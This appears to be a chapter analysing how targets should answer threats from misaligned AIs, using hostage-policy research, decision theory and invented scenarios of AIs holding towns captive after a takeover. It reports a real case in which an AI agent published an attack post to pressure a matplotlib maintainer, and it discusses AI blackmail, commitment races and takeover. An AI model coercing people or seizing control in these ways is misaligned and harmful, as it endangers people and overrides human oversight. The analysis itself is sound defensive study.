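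There has also been at least one case outside a simulation. In February 2026, an AI agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, and the agent published a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026). Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. The agent did the harm after a refusal, though it hadn't threatened him first. Writing the post took it almost no effort, so the case fits the cost test. A single case can't show how often agents would do this, and a person may have shaped this agent's instructions.

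### When an AI is the target

The opponents in Payne's crises mostly answered pressure with more pressure. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that threats influenced other AI agents less than deception did. If that holds for a rival AI deciding whether to save a town, a captor may gain more by faking evidence about the captives than by threatening them more harshly, so checking that evidence becomes more important.

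Developers can also change how a model responds to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* used 101 scenarios in which an agent had to give in to a threat or refuse. Each scenario had two versions. In one, the threatener threatened to harm something the agent's owner cared about, and in the other, only to waste the threatener's own money. Carrying out either threat would cost the threatener the same. The researchers wanted the agent to respond to both in the same way. Simply instructing it to do so worked much less well than training it on examples or having it translate the wasteful threat into the ordinary one before answering. In the translation method, the model made its final decision in a new conversation, because information that the original threat was harmless to the owner might make it less likely to give in.

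A misaligned AI can't safely assume that a rival AI will respond to threats as it did last year, because the rival's developers may have retrained it since. If the misaligned AI expects the rival to give in, but developers have trained the rival to refuse, it may make a threat that it wouldn't otherwise have made. The captives' safety will then depend on whether the misaligned AI backs down.

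## How the target's own policy changes the odds

An AI has little reason to threaten the town if it expects the rival AI to refuse to give up computing capacity for captives. But the same policy can endanger people the AI already holds. In March 1973 the militant group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum. Their demands included the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. Jenkins (2018) recounts in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* that President Nixon told a press conference the United States would not give in to blackmail, and that the captors heard his remarks on the news. Hours later they murdered two Americans and a Belgian. They might have done so anyway, but the refusal had removed one reason to wait.

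A target should judge a policy by its losses across all the threats it would face, since a policy of refusing may prevent some of them. Suppose it would face A threats over the years if it always gave in, and B threats if it always refused. Always giving in loses A × (D + c × W), while always refusing loses B × r × W. In the earlier example, where r was 0.30, c was 0.05, W was 100 and D was 20, giving in loses 25 per threat and refusing loses 30. Giving in therefore loses less on any single threat, but always refusing loses less overall if it prevents more than one in six of the threats the target would otherwise face. If AIs harm captives more readily to punish a known refuser, so that r rises to 0.50, refusing has to prevent more than half of them.

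### When a pledge never to negotiate deters

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit to never negotiating with hostage-takers. In their game, the government first decides how much to spend on protection, which sets the chance that an attempt to seize hostages fails. The hostage-takers then weigh that chance against the chance of a concession and decide whether to try. If they succeed, the government concedes or refuses.

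Suppose a misaligned AI is considering whether to seize a second town. It has a 20% chance of failing, which would lose it 10. If it succeeds, a concession gains it 20 and a refusal leaves it 5 worse off. With p as the chance of a concession, the attempt is worth

0.8 × (20p − 5(1 − p)) − 0.2 × 10 = 20p − 6.

The AI tries only if p, the chance that the target gives in, is above 30%, so a pledge not to give in can deter it without being completely believable. Better protection lets an even less believable pledge work. If the attempt had a 50% chance of failing, the AI would try only if p were above 60%.

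Sandler returned to the argument fifteen years later. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, list the conditions under which the pledge works as its supporters hope:

- The captors believe it.
- The government knows in advance what refusing would cost it.
- The captors gain only from a concession.
- The government spends enough on protection to stop captors from seizing anyone.

They doubt that any of these conditions would hold in practice. If the government could fully meet the last one, it would hardly need the pledge.

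The assumption about what captors gain is probably the weakest one for an AI. Human captors may want publicity or martyrdom, and Jenkins adds that some use hostages as shields against bombing. An AI could also want a shield, or workers. If holding the second town left the AI 5 better off even after a refusal, the attempt would be worth 12p + 2, which is positive even when p is zero, so no pledge would deter that AI from taking the town. If an AI already controls a town because people let it run the utilities, a pledge can no longer prevent the capture and can only discourage the threat.

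### Why a government may abandon the pledge

A government that pledges not to concede to hostage-takers doesn't know in advance who the hostages will be. Lapan and Sandler showed that it may regret the pledge if the captors seize someone important enough, because refusing is then worse for it than conceding. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, meaning that the government wants to announce it in advance but drop it when it has to carry it out.

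The decision rule gives the point at which a government would break its pledge. Suppose breaking it would damage the government's standing by 30, on top of the 20 it would lose by meeting the demand. With r − c at 0.25, the government keeps the pledge as long as it values the captives at less than 200, since 0.25 × 200 = 50. An AI that can work this out will look for captives the government values at more than 200.

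Governments have broken such pledges. Sandler and Arce mention that Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren seized at Maalot in 1974, and that the Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986. Jenkins notes that the captors in Lebanon kidnapped more people during the arms deliveries, which gave them more hostages to trade.

Sandler and Arce suggest holding a government to its word with something like a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for breaking it. An AI target might be able to bind itself more directly. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) proposes that an AI could publicly change its goals so that giving in to blackmail became very bad by its own standards. If the rival AI added 90 to D, its loss from giving in, D would be 110, and no threat to captives worth 100 could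 persuade it. The paper also notes that a blackmailing AI could change its own goals to make its threats believable.

A policy of refusing blackmail is also hard to apply because blackmail is hard to define. A barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays isn't a blackmailer, though the demand is similar in form. A target that refuses to respond to threats still needs to respond to warnings. If the misaligned AI would cut the town's power anyway because it is short of electricity, refusing its demand won't deter it, and a rule that classed every conditional demand as blackmail would stop the target from saving the town by supplying the missing electricity.

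### What happened to hostages whose governments refused

The best-known evidence against refusing concessions comes from New America, a Washington policy institute. Its *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) examined 1,185 Westerners whom terrorist, militant and pirate groups had taken hostage since 2001. Their captors murdered 90 of them, including 41 Americans and 14 Britons, although Americans made up only about a fifth of the hostages. The United States and Britain were the two countries in the study that strictly followed a no-concessions policy.

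The contrast was sharpest among hostages of jihadist groups. These groups freed 81% of hostages from the European Union (excluding Britain), 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans. In Syria, Islamic State murdered three of its four American hostages, and the fourth died in captivity. It released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates freed more than three quarters of the 130 Westerners they kidnapped, but only two of the eight Americans.

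New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken. Captors seized 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British. On these figures, refusing to pay made captivity much more dangerous without making it rarer.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about how often kidnappings happen. They compared groups of countries that conceded at different rates, using a statistical model that looks for points when the rate of kidnapping shifts. Concessions to captors encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013.

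In *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), Sandler says that a government that gets one person back by conceding can expect to lose about one more. If that's right, a target that concedes loses much more than the first demand. Let g be the average number of further threats that each concession brings. A target that keeps conceding loses D/(1 − g) in total, leaving aside any harm after compliance. With g at 0.5, a D of 20 becomes 40, so giving in makes sense only if r − c is above 0.40, instead of 0.20. As g approaches 1, the total grows without limit.

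The two findings can both be true. Jenkins cites a West Point study by Loertscher and Milton (2015) in which jihadist groups executed 47% of American hostages and 12% of other Western hostages. Suppose we use these rates as rough values for r and c, and set W at 100 and D at 20. Refusing then loses 47 per threat and giving in loses 32. Always refusing is still the better policy if giving in would increase the number of threats by more than 47%. The estimates of that increase for 2001 to 2013 are above 47%, and those for the longer period fall on both sides of it. Because the D of 20 is invented, this example can't settle whether American policy is right, but it does show that a high death rate among a refuser's citizens isn't enough to condemn refusing.

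### Why the studies can't give a simple verdict

The execution rates almost certainly exaggerate the policy's effect. Jihadist groups hated the United States, which was fighting them, and Jenkins thinks this hostility was a major reason for the killings. If that hostility explains half the gap in execution rates, the policy itself raised the chance of death from 12% to about 30%. Refusing would then lose 30 per threat, compared with 32 for giving in, so refusing would be better even if it deterred nobody.

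British hostages show how much the captor matters. Jihadist groups murdered 32% of the British hostages they held, while other captors murdered 6%. Britain's policy was the same in both cases, though many of the other captors wanted money and private parties paid it. French cases suggest that the target's policy matters too. Jenkins reports Loertscher and Milton's observation that jihadists saw France much as they saw America, yet released far more French hostages than American ones. New America's records show that 12 of 16 French hostage deaths came after France decided in 2010 to pay less and attempt more rescues. But some of those hostages died in the rescues or in reprisal for them, and France never stopped paying entirely.

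How captors choose hostages also distorts the comparison. Captors in war zones often seize whoever is within reach and learn their nationality afterwards, so a government's policy may affect what happens to its hostages without affecting who becomes one. We can't learn much about deterrence from counts by nationality unless we know how many citizens of each country were within reach. Sandler expects Americans to remain the favourite target whatever Washington does, and to be taken even more often if Washington pays, but a raw total can't test that prediction.

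Governments also did not divide neatly into those that paid and those that refused. Jenkins reports that in Brandt and colleagues' data for 2001 to 2013, captors obtained some concession in 10.7% of cases involving Americans, 10.4% of those involving Britons, and 23.8% of those involving citizens of the countries best known for conceding. Some deals surely went unrecorded. Faure (2003), in *Negotiating with Terrorists*, writes that governments usually conceal their concessions, which makes it hard for both captors and researchers to know a government's real policy.

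Brazil and Uruguay responded differently to kidnappings around 1970. Brazil freed 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in June 1970, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, who was kidnapped that December. Uruguay refused to make such exchanges, but its guerrillas kept kidnapping people, often for publicity. Kidnappings declined in both countries after the authorities broke up the groups responsible, and Jenkins considers this more important than any policy on concessions.

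Little of this transfers directly to an AI. An AI may not hate anyone, and it would probably know whose citizens it was holding. It could then do what some terrorists already do and kill citizens of a government that refuses to pay in order to frighten one that pays. A target that refuses alone can therefore put its own people in much more danger than it would if every target refused.

Different policies can also interfere with each other. In 2014, American forces tried to rescue hostages from al-Qaeda in Yemen. Pierre Korkie, a South African hostage, was among those who died. His captors had been due to release him within hours for a ransom of $200,000.

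The size of the concession matters too. According to New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* (2017), ransoms supplied at most about 4% of Islamic State's income in 2014. Gaining a fifth of a rival's computing capacity could strengthen a misaligned AI far more than ransoms strengthened Islamic State, which is a reason to set D higher for an AI's demand than the human cases suggest.

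### Threatening the threatener

Besides refusing, a target can make a counterthreat by declaring that it will retaliate if the AI makes its threat or carries it out. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds a counterthreat to its example of Alice, who demanded $1,000 from Bob and has a button that would cost him $10,000 and her $500. Bob now has a button too, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, pressing her button effectively costs her $2,500 and him $11,000.

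| | Alice's button alone | Bob certain to retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's possible gain divided by her possible loss | 2 | 0.4 |
| Bob's loss divided by Alice's loss | 20 | 4.4 |
| Threat worth making if the chance of refusal is below | 67% | 29% |

(The bottom row assumes that Alice presses her button whenever Bob refuses.)

The counterthreat also gives Bob slightly more reason to pay Alice, because if she is going to press regardless, he now stands to lose $11,000 instead of $10,000. His retaliation is also as open to doubt as her threat, because once his money is gone, pressing his button loses him another $1,000 and recovers nothing. If Alice thinks he would press it half the time, her expected loss is $1,500, and her threat is worth making as long as the chance of refusal is below 40%. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that people find it easier to commit themselves to retaliation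 than to extortion. That may be true of an angry government, but there is less reason to expect it of a rival AI.

A target that values the captives also has trouble making its counterthreat believable, because retaliating could kill those who are still alive. Suppose the AI kills 30 of the 3,000 townspeople, and a strike on its data centres would carry a 10% chance of cutting off the water and killing everyone else. If the government values all 3,000 lives at 100, the survivors are worth 99, so the strike carries an expected loss of 9.9. The AI can see this, and will doubt the counterthreat unless the government has more than 9.9 to gain by striking. This reason for doubt disappears if the AI kills everyone, but the government needs a believable counterthreat against smaller killings too.

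A government whose citizens are held captive in a town has a better chance of deterring the AI with retaliation that can't harm the survivors. It could destroy a chip factory in another country, or stop selling the AI something the town doesn't need. An ally with no citizens in the town could also retaliate without fearing for them, though it would have less reason to. *Factors of extortion scenarios* proposes that potential targets promise each other such help in advance. If ten governments did so, an AI that threatened one of them could gain only what that government had, but might face retaliation from all ten.

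The same essay considers punishing threats even if the threatener never carries them out. This would discourage an AI from making the threat, but, as with the Italian kidnappers, the target should reserve a heavier penalty for actual harm.

Retaliation also has to hurt something the captor cares about. After Uruguayan guerrillas kidnapped the American official Dan Mitrione in 1970, Washington urged Uruguay to warn them that it would execute prominent prisoners from their movement if he died. The guerrillas killed him. In the kidnapping data, Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally didn't reduce kidnappings, which they attributed to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups. Jenkins's finding that kidnappings fall after the authorities destroy the gangs doesn't contradict this, because a destroyed gang can't kidnap anyone, whether or not it feared retaliation.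 An AI with copies in many places might not be much troubled by losing one data centre, though if it wants resources, it should still dislike losing them.

### Refusing an AI that can predict the answer

Some decision theorists argue that a target should refuse even a threat it completely believes, if the threatener decided whether to make it by predicting the target's answer. Suppose the misaligned AI switches on the device at the dam only when it expects the rival to comply. The town is then in danger because the rival is the kind of agent that gives in. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) holds that an agent in this position should treat its choice as determining what its decision procedure does everywhere, including in the threatener's prediction. When it considers refusing, it should therefore imagine a world in which the threat was never made.

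The argument doesn't need a perfect predictor. Let a be the chance that the AI predicts the rival's answer correctly. A rival that always complies receives the threat with probability a and loses 20 each time. One that always refuses receives it with probability 1 − a and, because the device can't be stopped, loses 100. Refusing is the better policy when

a > W / (W + D),

which here means an accuracy above 83%. At 90%, refusing loses 10 on average and complying loses 18. At 75%, refusing loses 25 and complying 15.

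One objection is that the rival, once it has received the threat, knows that the device is on, and refusing can't undo the AI's decision to threaten the town. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) answers by asking what kind of agent we would want to build if it might face blackmail. We would choose its policy, a rule that gives an action for each possible observation, before knowing which observation it would make. The best policy is to refuse, and an agent that follows it refuses even after seeing the threat. Theorists call such an agent updateless because it doesn't revise its policy based on what it observes.

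Lapan and Sandler address the same problem. They expect a government to break its pledge not to negotiate when the captives are valuable enough, and look for outside penalties to stop it. The decision theorists instead want an agent that would keep the pledge without penalties. A human government is unlikely to become such an agent, because it faces elections and the captives' funerals would be televised. The developers of an AI that cares about humans could at least try to build one, because they can settle its policy before anyone threatens it.

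The argument's strength depends on whether the misaligned AI based its decision on a forecast of how this target would respond. If the AI threatens every target it can reach, a policy of refusing won't prevent the threat, and the target again has to compare r and c. The AI probably made such a forecast if it studied the target for months and demanded just what the target could bear to lose, but probably didn't if it sent the same message to forty governments.

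### When both sides bind themselves first

The misaligned AI may also have committed to a policy before it considered what the target would do. A comment on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* raises this objection to the whole approach. A target gains by adopting a policy that doesn't depend on what the threatener does, because the threatener then has to adapt to it, but the threatener gains in the same way by committing first.

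The table gives the results for the town, with the AI's gain or loss first and the target's second.

| | Target free to comply | Target bound to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| AI bound to punish refusal | +20, −20 | −35, −100 |
| AI free to back down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Each side wants to commit first and have the other learn of it before committing. If both commit without knowing that the other has, the dam opens, though neither wanted it to.

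Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes how rational agents could end up there. He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and give no weight to how a situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to believable threats unless their reputation matters enough. Among such agents, whoever commits first controls the others, so each has a reason to commit before thinking the matter through. An agent counts as first if it commits before learning about the other's commitment, even if the other made it years ago.

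In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each decide early on to punish bullies severely. They use slightly different formulas for a fair division, so a demand that seems reasonable to one counts as bullying to the other. When they meet, their commitments lock them into war. Kokotajlo thinks AIs may be more prone to this than people because they could commit themselves by editing their own code. They might also be harder to retaliate against, and worry less about looking weak if they don't expect to meet other powerful agents.

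He was tentative about these claims when he wrote them, and others have disputed how serious the danger is. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that smart agents should be expected to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but calls the usual arguments for that conclusion overconfident. In 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent could escape the race by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Its author soon found a possibly fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the method could stop a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster.

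A target can make the clash less harmful by refusing only some of the time. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* discusses an opponent who demands $9 of a shared $10 and won't budge. If the other player accepts slightly less than five times in nine, the opponent averages just under $5, slightly less than an even split would give it. In the town's case, an AI that has bound itself to its threat gains 20 from compliance and loses 35 from a refusal. If the target complied 60% of the time, the AI would lose 2 on average, so the threat wouldn't be worth making. If the AI made it anyway, the captives would have a 60% chance of survival, compared with none if the target always refused.

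This works less well against an AI that often backs down. If the AI would carry out the threat after only 30% of refusals, it loses 10.5 on average when the target refuses, and the target has to comply less than about 34% of the time to make the threat unprofitable. A pure bluffer loses nothing when the target refuses, so any chance of compliance makes the threat profitable. The target must also follow the result of the lottery. If it draws a refusal but complies anyway because the captives are too valuable, the AI will learn that the chance of compliance was higher than the target had announced.

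The AI can try to get around the target's policy by committing to its threat without finding out what the policy is. It still needs at least 64% of targets to comply to come out ahead, so it should expect to lose if most targets are known to refuse. If most targets comply, a lone refuser gets little protection from its policy, because the AI had no particular reason to expect that target to refuse.

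Before relying on a policy of refusing concessions, a target should find out whether the AI could have known of the policy when it committed itself to the threat. A government that passed a law against concessions ten years earlier, and has kept to it since, can reasonably hope that the AI took the law into account. If the government announces the same law on Thursday, when the AI has already committed itself to opening the dam on Friday, the law can no longer deter the AI, and obeying it would rule out a concession, the one thing that might still keep the gates shut.

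## Three threats assessed from start to finish

The three cases below and their numbers are invented, though each number has a reason behind it. In all three, the target starts out standing to lose 100 (W) if the threatened harm occurs and 15 (D) if it meets the demand. Under the decision rule, the target should therefore give in only if doing so lowers the chance of harm by more than 15 percentage points. The cases differ in who holds the captives, who can see them and what happens afterwards, including whether further demands add to D.

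### A rival AI that can watch the town

A misaligned AI runs a town of 3,000 people. It tells a rival AI, which values human lives, to hand over some computing capacity within five days, or it will pipe untreated water into the town until people fall ill. The rival has a satellite overhead and its own sensors downstream, so it knows the townspeople are there, and it would notice an outbreak. The two AIs expect to deal with each other for years, and other possible targets are watching.

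In the cost test, injuring the townspeople left the AI 15 worse off before counting any gain in reputation. This rival can retaliate strongly, so we assume a loss of 22. If the AI's reputation is again worth between 10 and 30, the AI gains from the harm only when that value is above 22, which is 40% of the range. The AI has announced no device and has no record of earlier refusals that would change the estimate, so r is 0.40.

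After the rival had paid, poisoning the town would be just as visible and would ruin the AI's chances of being paid again. Deliberate harm is therefore unlikely, but an accident is still possible. Schelling noted that a gun pointed at someone may go off before that person can comply. An AI that has already opened the pipes around its filters to show it is serious runs a similar risk. Setting c at 0.05 allows for such an accident.

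Giving in then reduces the expected loss from harm by 0.35 × 100 = 35 and adds a loss of only 15. If this were the only demand the rival would ever face, it should hand over the capacity.

The AI will probably make more demands, because the long relationship that makes its promise believable also gives it many chances to do so. Sechser, in *Militarized Compellent Threats*, reports an argument by Posen that giving in to a compellent threat invites further predation, while giving in to a deterrent one does not. If conceding now invites two more demands of the same size, D becomes 45, which is more than 35, so the rival should refuse.

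A fuller calculation gives the same answer. The rival loses 15 with each concession and runs a new 5% risk of an accident, so conceding three times loses about 57 on average, while refusing at once loses 40, assuming a refusal ends the series. Conceding now and refusing next time loses about 58 if the next threat is as believable as this one, because the rival loses 15 and then still faces the same 40% risk.

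The rival can't be certain about future demands. If it thinks there will be either two more or none, then under the simple rule it should refuse when the chance of two more is above two thirds. The AI could respond by asking for less. If the rival would lose 11 by meeting each of three demands, it would lose 33 in total, and it should meet them.

The rival should comply instead if it had evidence that this was the AI's last demand on it. For example, the AI might need the capacity for only one project, and the rival might be able to check how much the project required. The AI would also have to expect later dealings with others, because otherwise it would have no reputation at stake. If r fell below 0.20 or c rose above 0.25, the rival should refuse even a final demand.

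### The last free humans

In the second case, an AI has defeated all its rivals. It holds 50,000 people in a city who do no work for it. A few thousand others still live freely in a mountain valley, with their own power station and a radio link to the city. The AI threatens to stop sending food to the city unless the valley hands over its store of refined copper.

Cutting off the food would save the AI resources, and nobody is strong enough to punish it. The AI might also want the valley to take its next demand seriously. Starvation would take weeks, so it would have time to relent, but it has little reason to. An r of 0.60 seems fair.

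Most of those reasons would still apply after the copper arrived. The AI would still have to feed the people in the city, and the valley would still be unable to punish it. Redwood Research's notes on AI takeover guess that about half of all living people would die if misaligned AIs seized power, many of them as a side effect of industrial growth. That rough guess is about takeovers in general and doesn't cover captives whose friends have just delivered a ransom. It is still a reasonable starting point for people the AI has no use for, so we set c at 0.50.

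Thompson argues that the worst outcome for humanity requires three conditions: people can't punish the AI, they can't escape to a rival, and the AI is short-sighted. The first two hold in the city. A patient AI would be no safer for these captives, because they produce nothing it would want later.

Handing over the copper would raise the captives' chance of survival from 40% to 50%. This lowers the expected loss from harm by 0.10 × 100 = 10, which is less than the 15 that the copper is worth. The valley should therefore refuse, even though this is the most believable of the three threats.

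A believable assurance would change the answer even if it lowered c only modestly, because the valley should give in once c falls below 0.45. But it is hard to find anything that would make so powerful an AI keep its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a related problem between states, which is how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use a decisive advantage in AI to destroy them. Patell and Guest expect public promises to do little to reassure those adversaries, because a state that has outgrown all the others has little to fear from a ruined reputation. They are more hopeful about valuable assets that the state would forfeit if it broke its word.

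The AI's promises are also weak, because the weakness comes from the imbalance of power. The remedy works less well here, because somebody has to hold the forfeited assets, and nobody in this case could keep them from the AI.

Targets can also believe an assurance that later fails. The opening chapter of *The Art of Coercion*, "When Do Threats Work?", recounts how Britain and the United States spent months persuading Muammar Qaddafi that they wouldn't attack Libya if he gave up his nuclear programme. He agreed in 2003, and eight years later British and American air power helped to topple him.

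The valley would do better to give the AI a small load of copper each time it hands over a busload of captives from the city. If the AI refused, the valley should estimate both r and c again.

### Captives nobody can see

Last winter an AI took over a mining settlement on a remote island and cut every cable. It now tells a government across the ocean that all 3,000 inhabitants are alive in the mine, and that it will kill them unless the government sends it secret chip designs. It attaches photographs and recordings. Satellites can't see underground, and the AI has not let any ship land.

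The inhabitants were certainly there before the takeover. But the AI could have faked the photographs and recordings, and it refused a request to release one miner. The government puts the chance that the inhabitants are alive at 0.5.

If the captives are alive, the AI has little to gain by killing them after a refusal, because no other target would find out. The government can't rule out a vengeful AI or a hidden device, so it puts the chance of unseen harm at 0.10. It sets c at zero, which makes the case for giving in as strong as possible, even though an AI that would kill in secret after a refusal might well do so after compliance too.

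The threat is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.10 × 100 = 5, a third of what the designs are worth, and the government should refuse. Doubling either probability would raise the figure only to 10. Claiming more captives would change the answer only if the AI claimed more than three times as many and the government believed it just as readily.

Independent inspection could reverse the decision to refuse, but one visit would not be enough. If an inspector landed, found all 3,000 alive and left, the threat would be worth 10, and the government should still refuse. Proof of life can't affect this decision, so the government shouldn't concede anything to get it.

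Inspectors who stayed would make more difference, because other targets would hear about any killing. If their presence gave the AI the same incentives as the AI in the watched town, with r at 0.40 and c at 0.05, giving in would save 35, and the government should send the designs.

That is a poor reason to ask for inspectors. Without them, the government refuses and expects to lose 5. With them, it has an even chance of finding living captives, in which case it gives in and loses 20 (15 for the designs and 5 for the remaining risk). Its expected loss doubles to 10. Inspectors might still be worth sending if they could help with a rescue, but in the bargaining the AI has more to gain from them than the government does.

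### What would change each answer

The table compares what giving in would save with what it would lose when one condition changes at a time. The losses for the rival AI include the two further demands, except where it knows that this demand is the last.

| Change | Rival AI | Last free humans | Distant government |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 against 45: refuse | 10 against 15: refuse | 5 against 15: refuse |
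| Known last demand | 35 against 15: give in | No change | No change |
| Fully believable assurance that the captives will be safe | 40 against 45: refuse | 60 against 15: give in | No change |
| Inspectors who stay | No change | No change | 35 against 15: give in |
| Verified automatic device | 95 against 45: give in | 50 against 15: give in | 50 against 15: give in |

The rival AI is concerned about further demands, so it would need a promise that there won't be any, not just an assurance about the captives' safety.

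Adding the device is the only change that reverses all three answers. The device has to pass the three tests described earlier, and the table assumes that it never goes off by mistake. It makes r certain but does not change the AI's other reasons for harming the captives. The free humans would then be right to give up their copper, even though the people in the city would still have only a 50% chance of surviving.

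If an AI without the device would behave as each case describes, the rival AI should give in once it is about 17% confident that the device is real, the distant government at about 22%, and the free humans at 13%. In the earlier example, a bare announcement left the target 15% confident. That would be enough to change the free humans' answer, so they have the most reason to check such a claim carefully.

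### Common errors

A threat's severity belongs in W, but officials who read a horrifying message may also treat its severity as evidence that the AI means it. Suppose the island AI threatens something twice as bad, so that W rises to 200. The threat is then worth 10, and the government should still refuse. If the officials are shaken enough to also raise the chance of harm from 0.10 to 0.20, the threat is worth 20, and they give in because they have counted the severity twice. Greater severity can even reduce r, since Schelling thought a threat could be too large only when its size made people stop believing it.

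Complying just because a threat is believable is also a mistake. A valley council that compared an expected loss of 60 with the value of its copper would hand the copper over at once, overlooking the loss of 50 it would still face afterwards.

Victims of ransomware have often avoided this mistake. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the last chapter of *The Art of Coercion*, describes the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which struck 230,000 computers in 150 countries and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. The harm was beyond doubt because the files were already locked. A week later, only about 300 victims had paid. Some probably had backups or didn't need the files, but many doubted that paying would get their files back, and the hackers made little effort to restore them.

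The opposite mistake is to ignore a threat because the AI will probably back down. If the rival AI had known that it faced a single, final demand, refusing would still have had a 60% chance of doing no harm. But refusing would have lost it 40 on average, twice as much as giving in.

Some targets count only the current demand. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* gives an example from 1941, when the United States was restricting oil exports to Japan to make it change its conduct in Asia. Japan offered significant concessions on 28 August, and President Roosevelt added two conditions on 3 September. When Japan was again prepared to comply in November, he made ten more demands. Japanese leaders came to believe that no concession would end the embargo, which was one of the reasons they decided to go to war. A target that counted only the August concessions would have badly underestimated D.

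When the decision is close, it is safer to estimate the gap between r and c directly than to argue about the exact value of r. In the valley, a shift of just over five percentage points in either r or c would reverse the decision, and nobody could estimate either of them that precisely. The council can estimate the gap by asking what the AI would do differently after receiving the copper. If the AI is more dangerous than the council thought, and the true figures are 0.80 and 0.70, the gap is still 0.10 and the decision is the same.

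Finally, people tend to judge the decision by what happened next. If the rival AI correctly refuses the first of three demands, the town still has a 40% chance of being poisoned, and if it is, the survivors will probably say that the rival should have given in. Giving in can also get too much credit. Suppose the valley hands over its copper, which raises the city people's chance of living from 40% to 50%, and they live. In four out of five such cases, they would have lived anyway.
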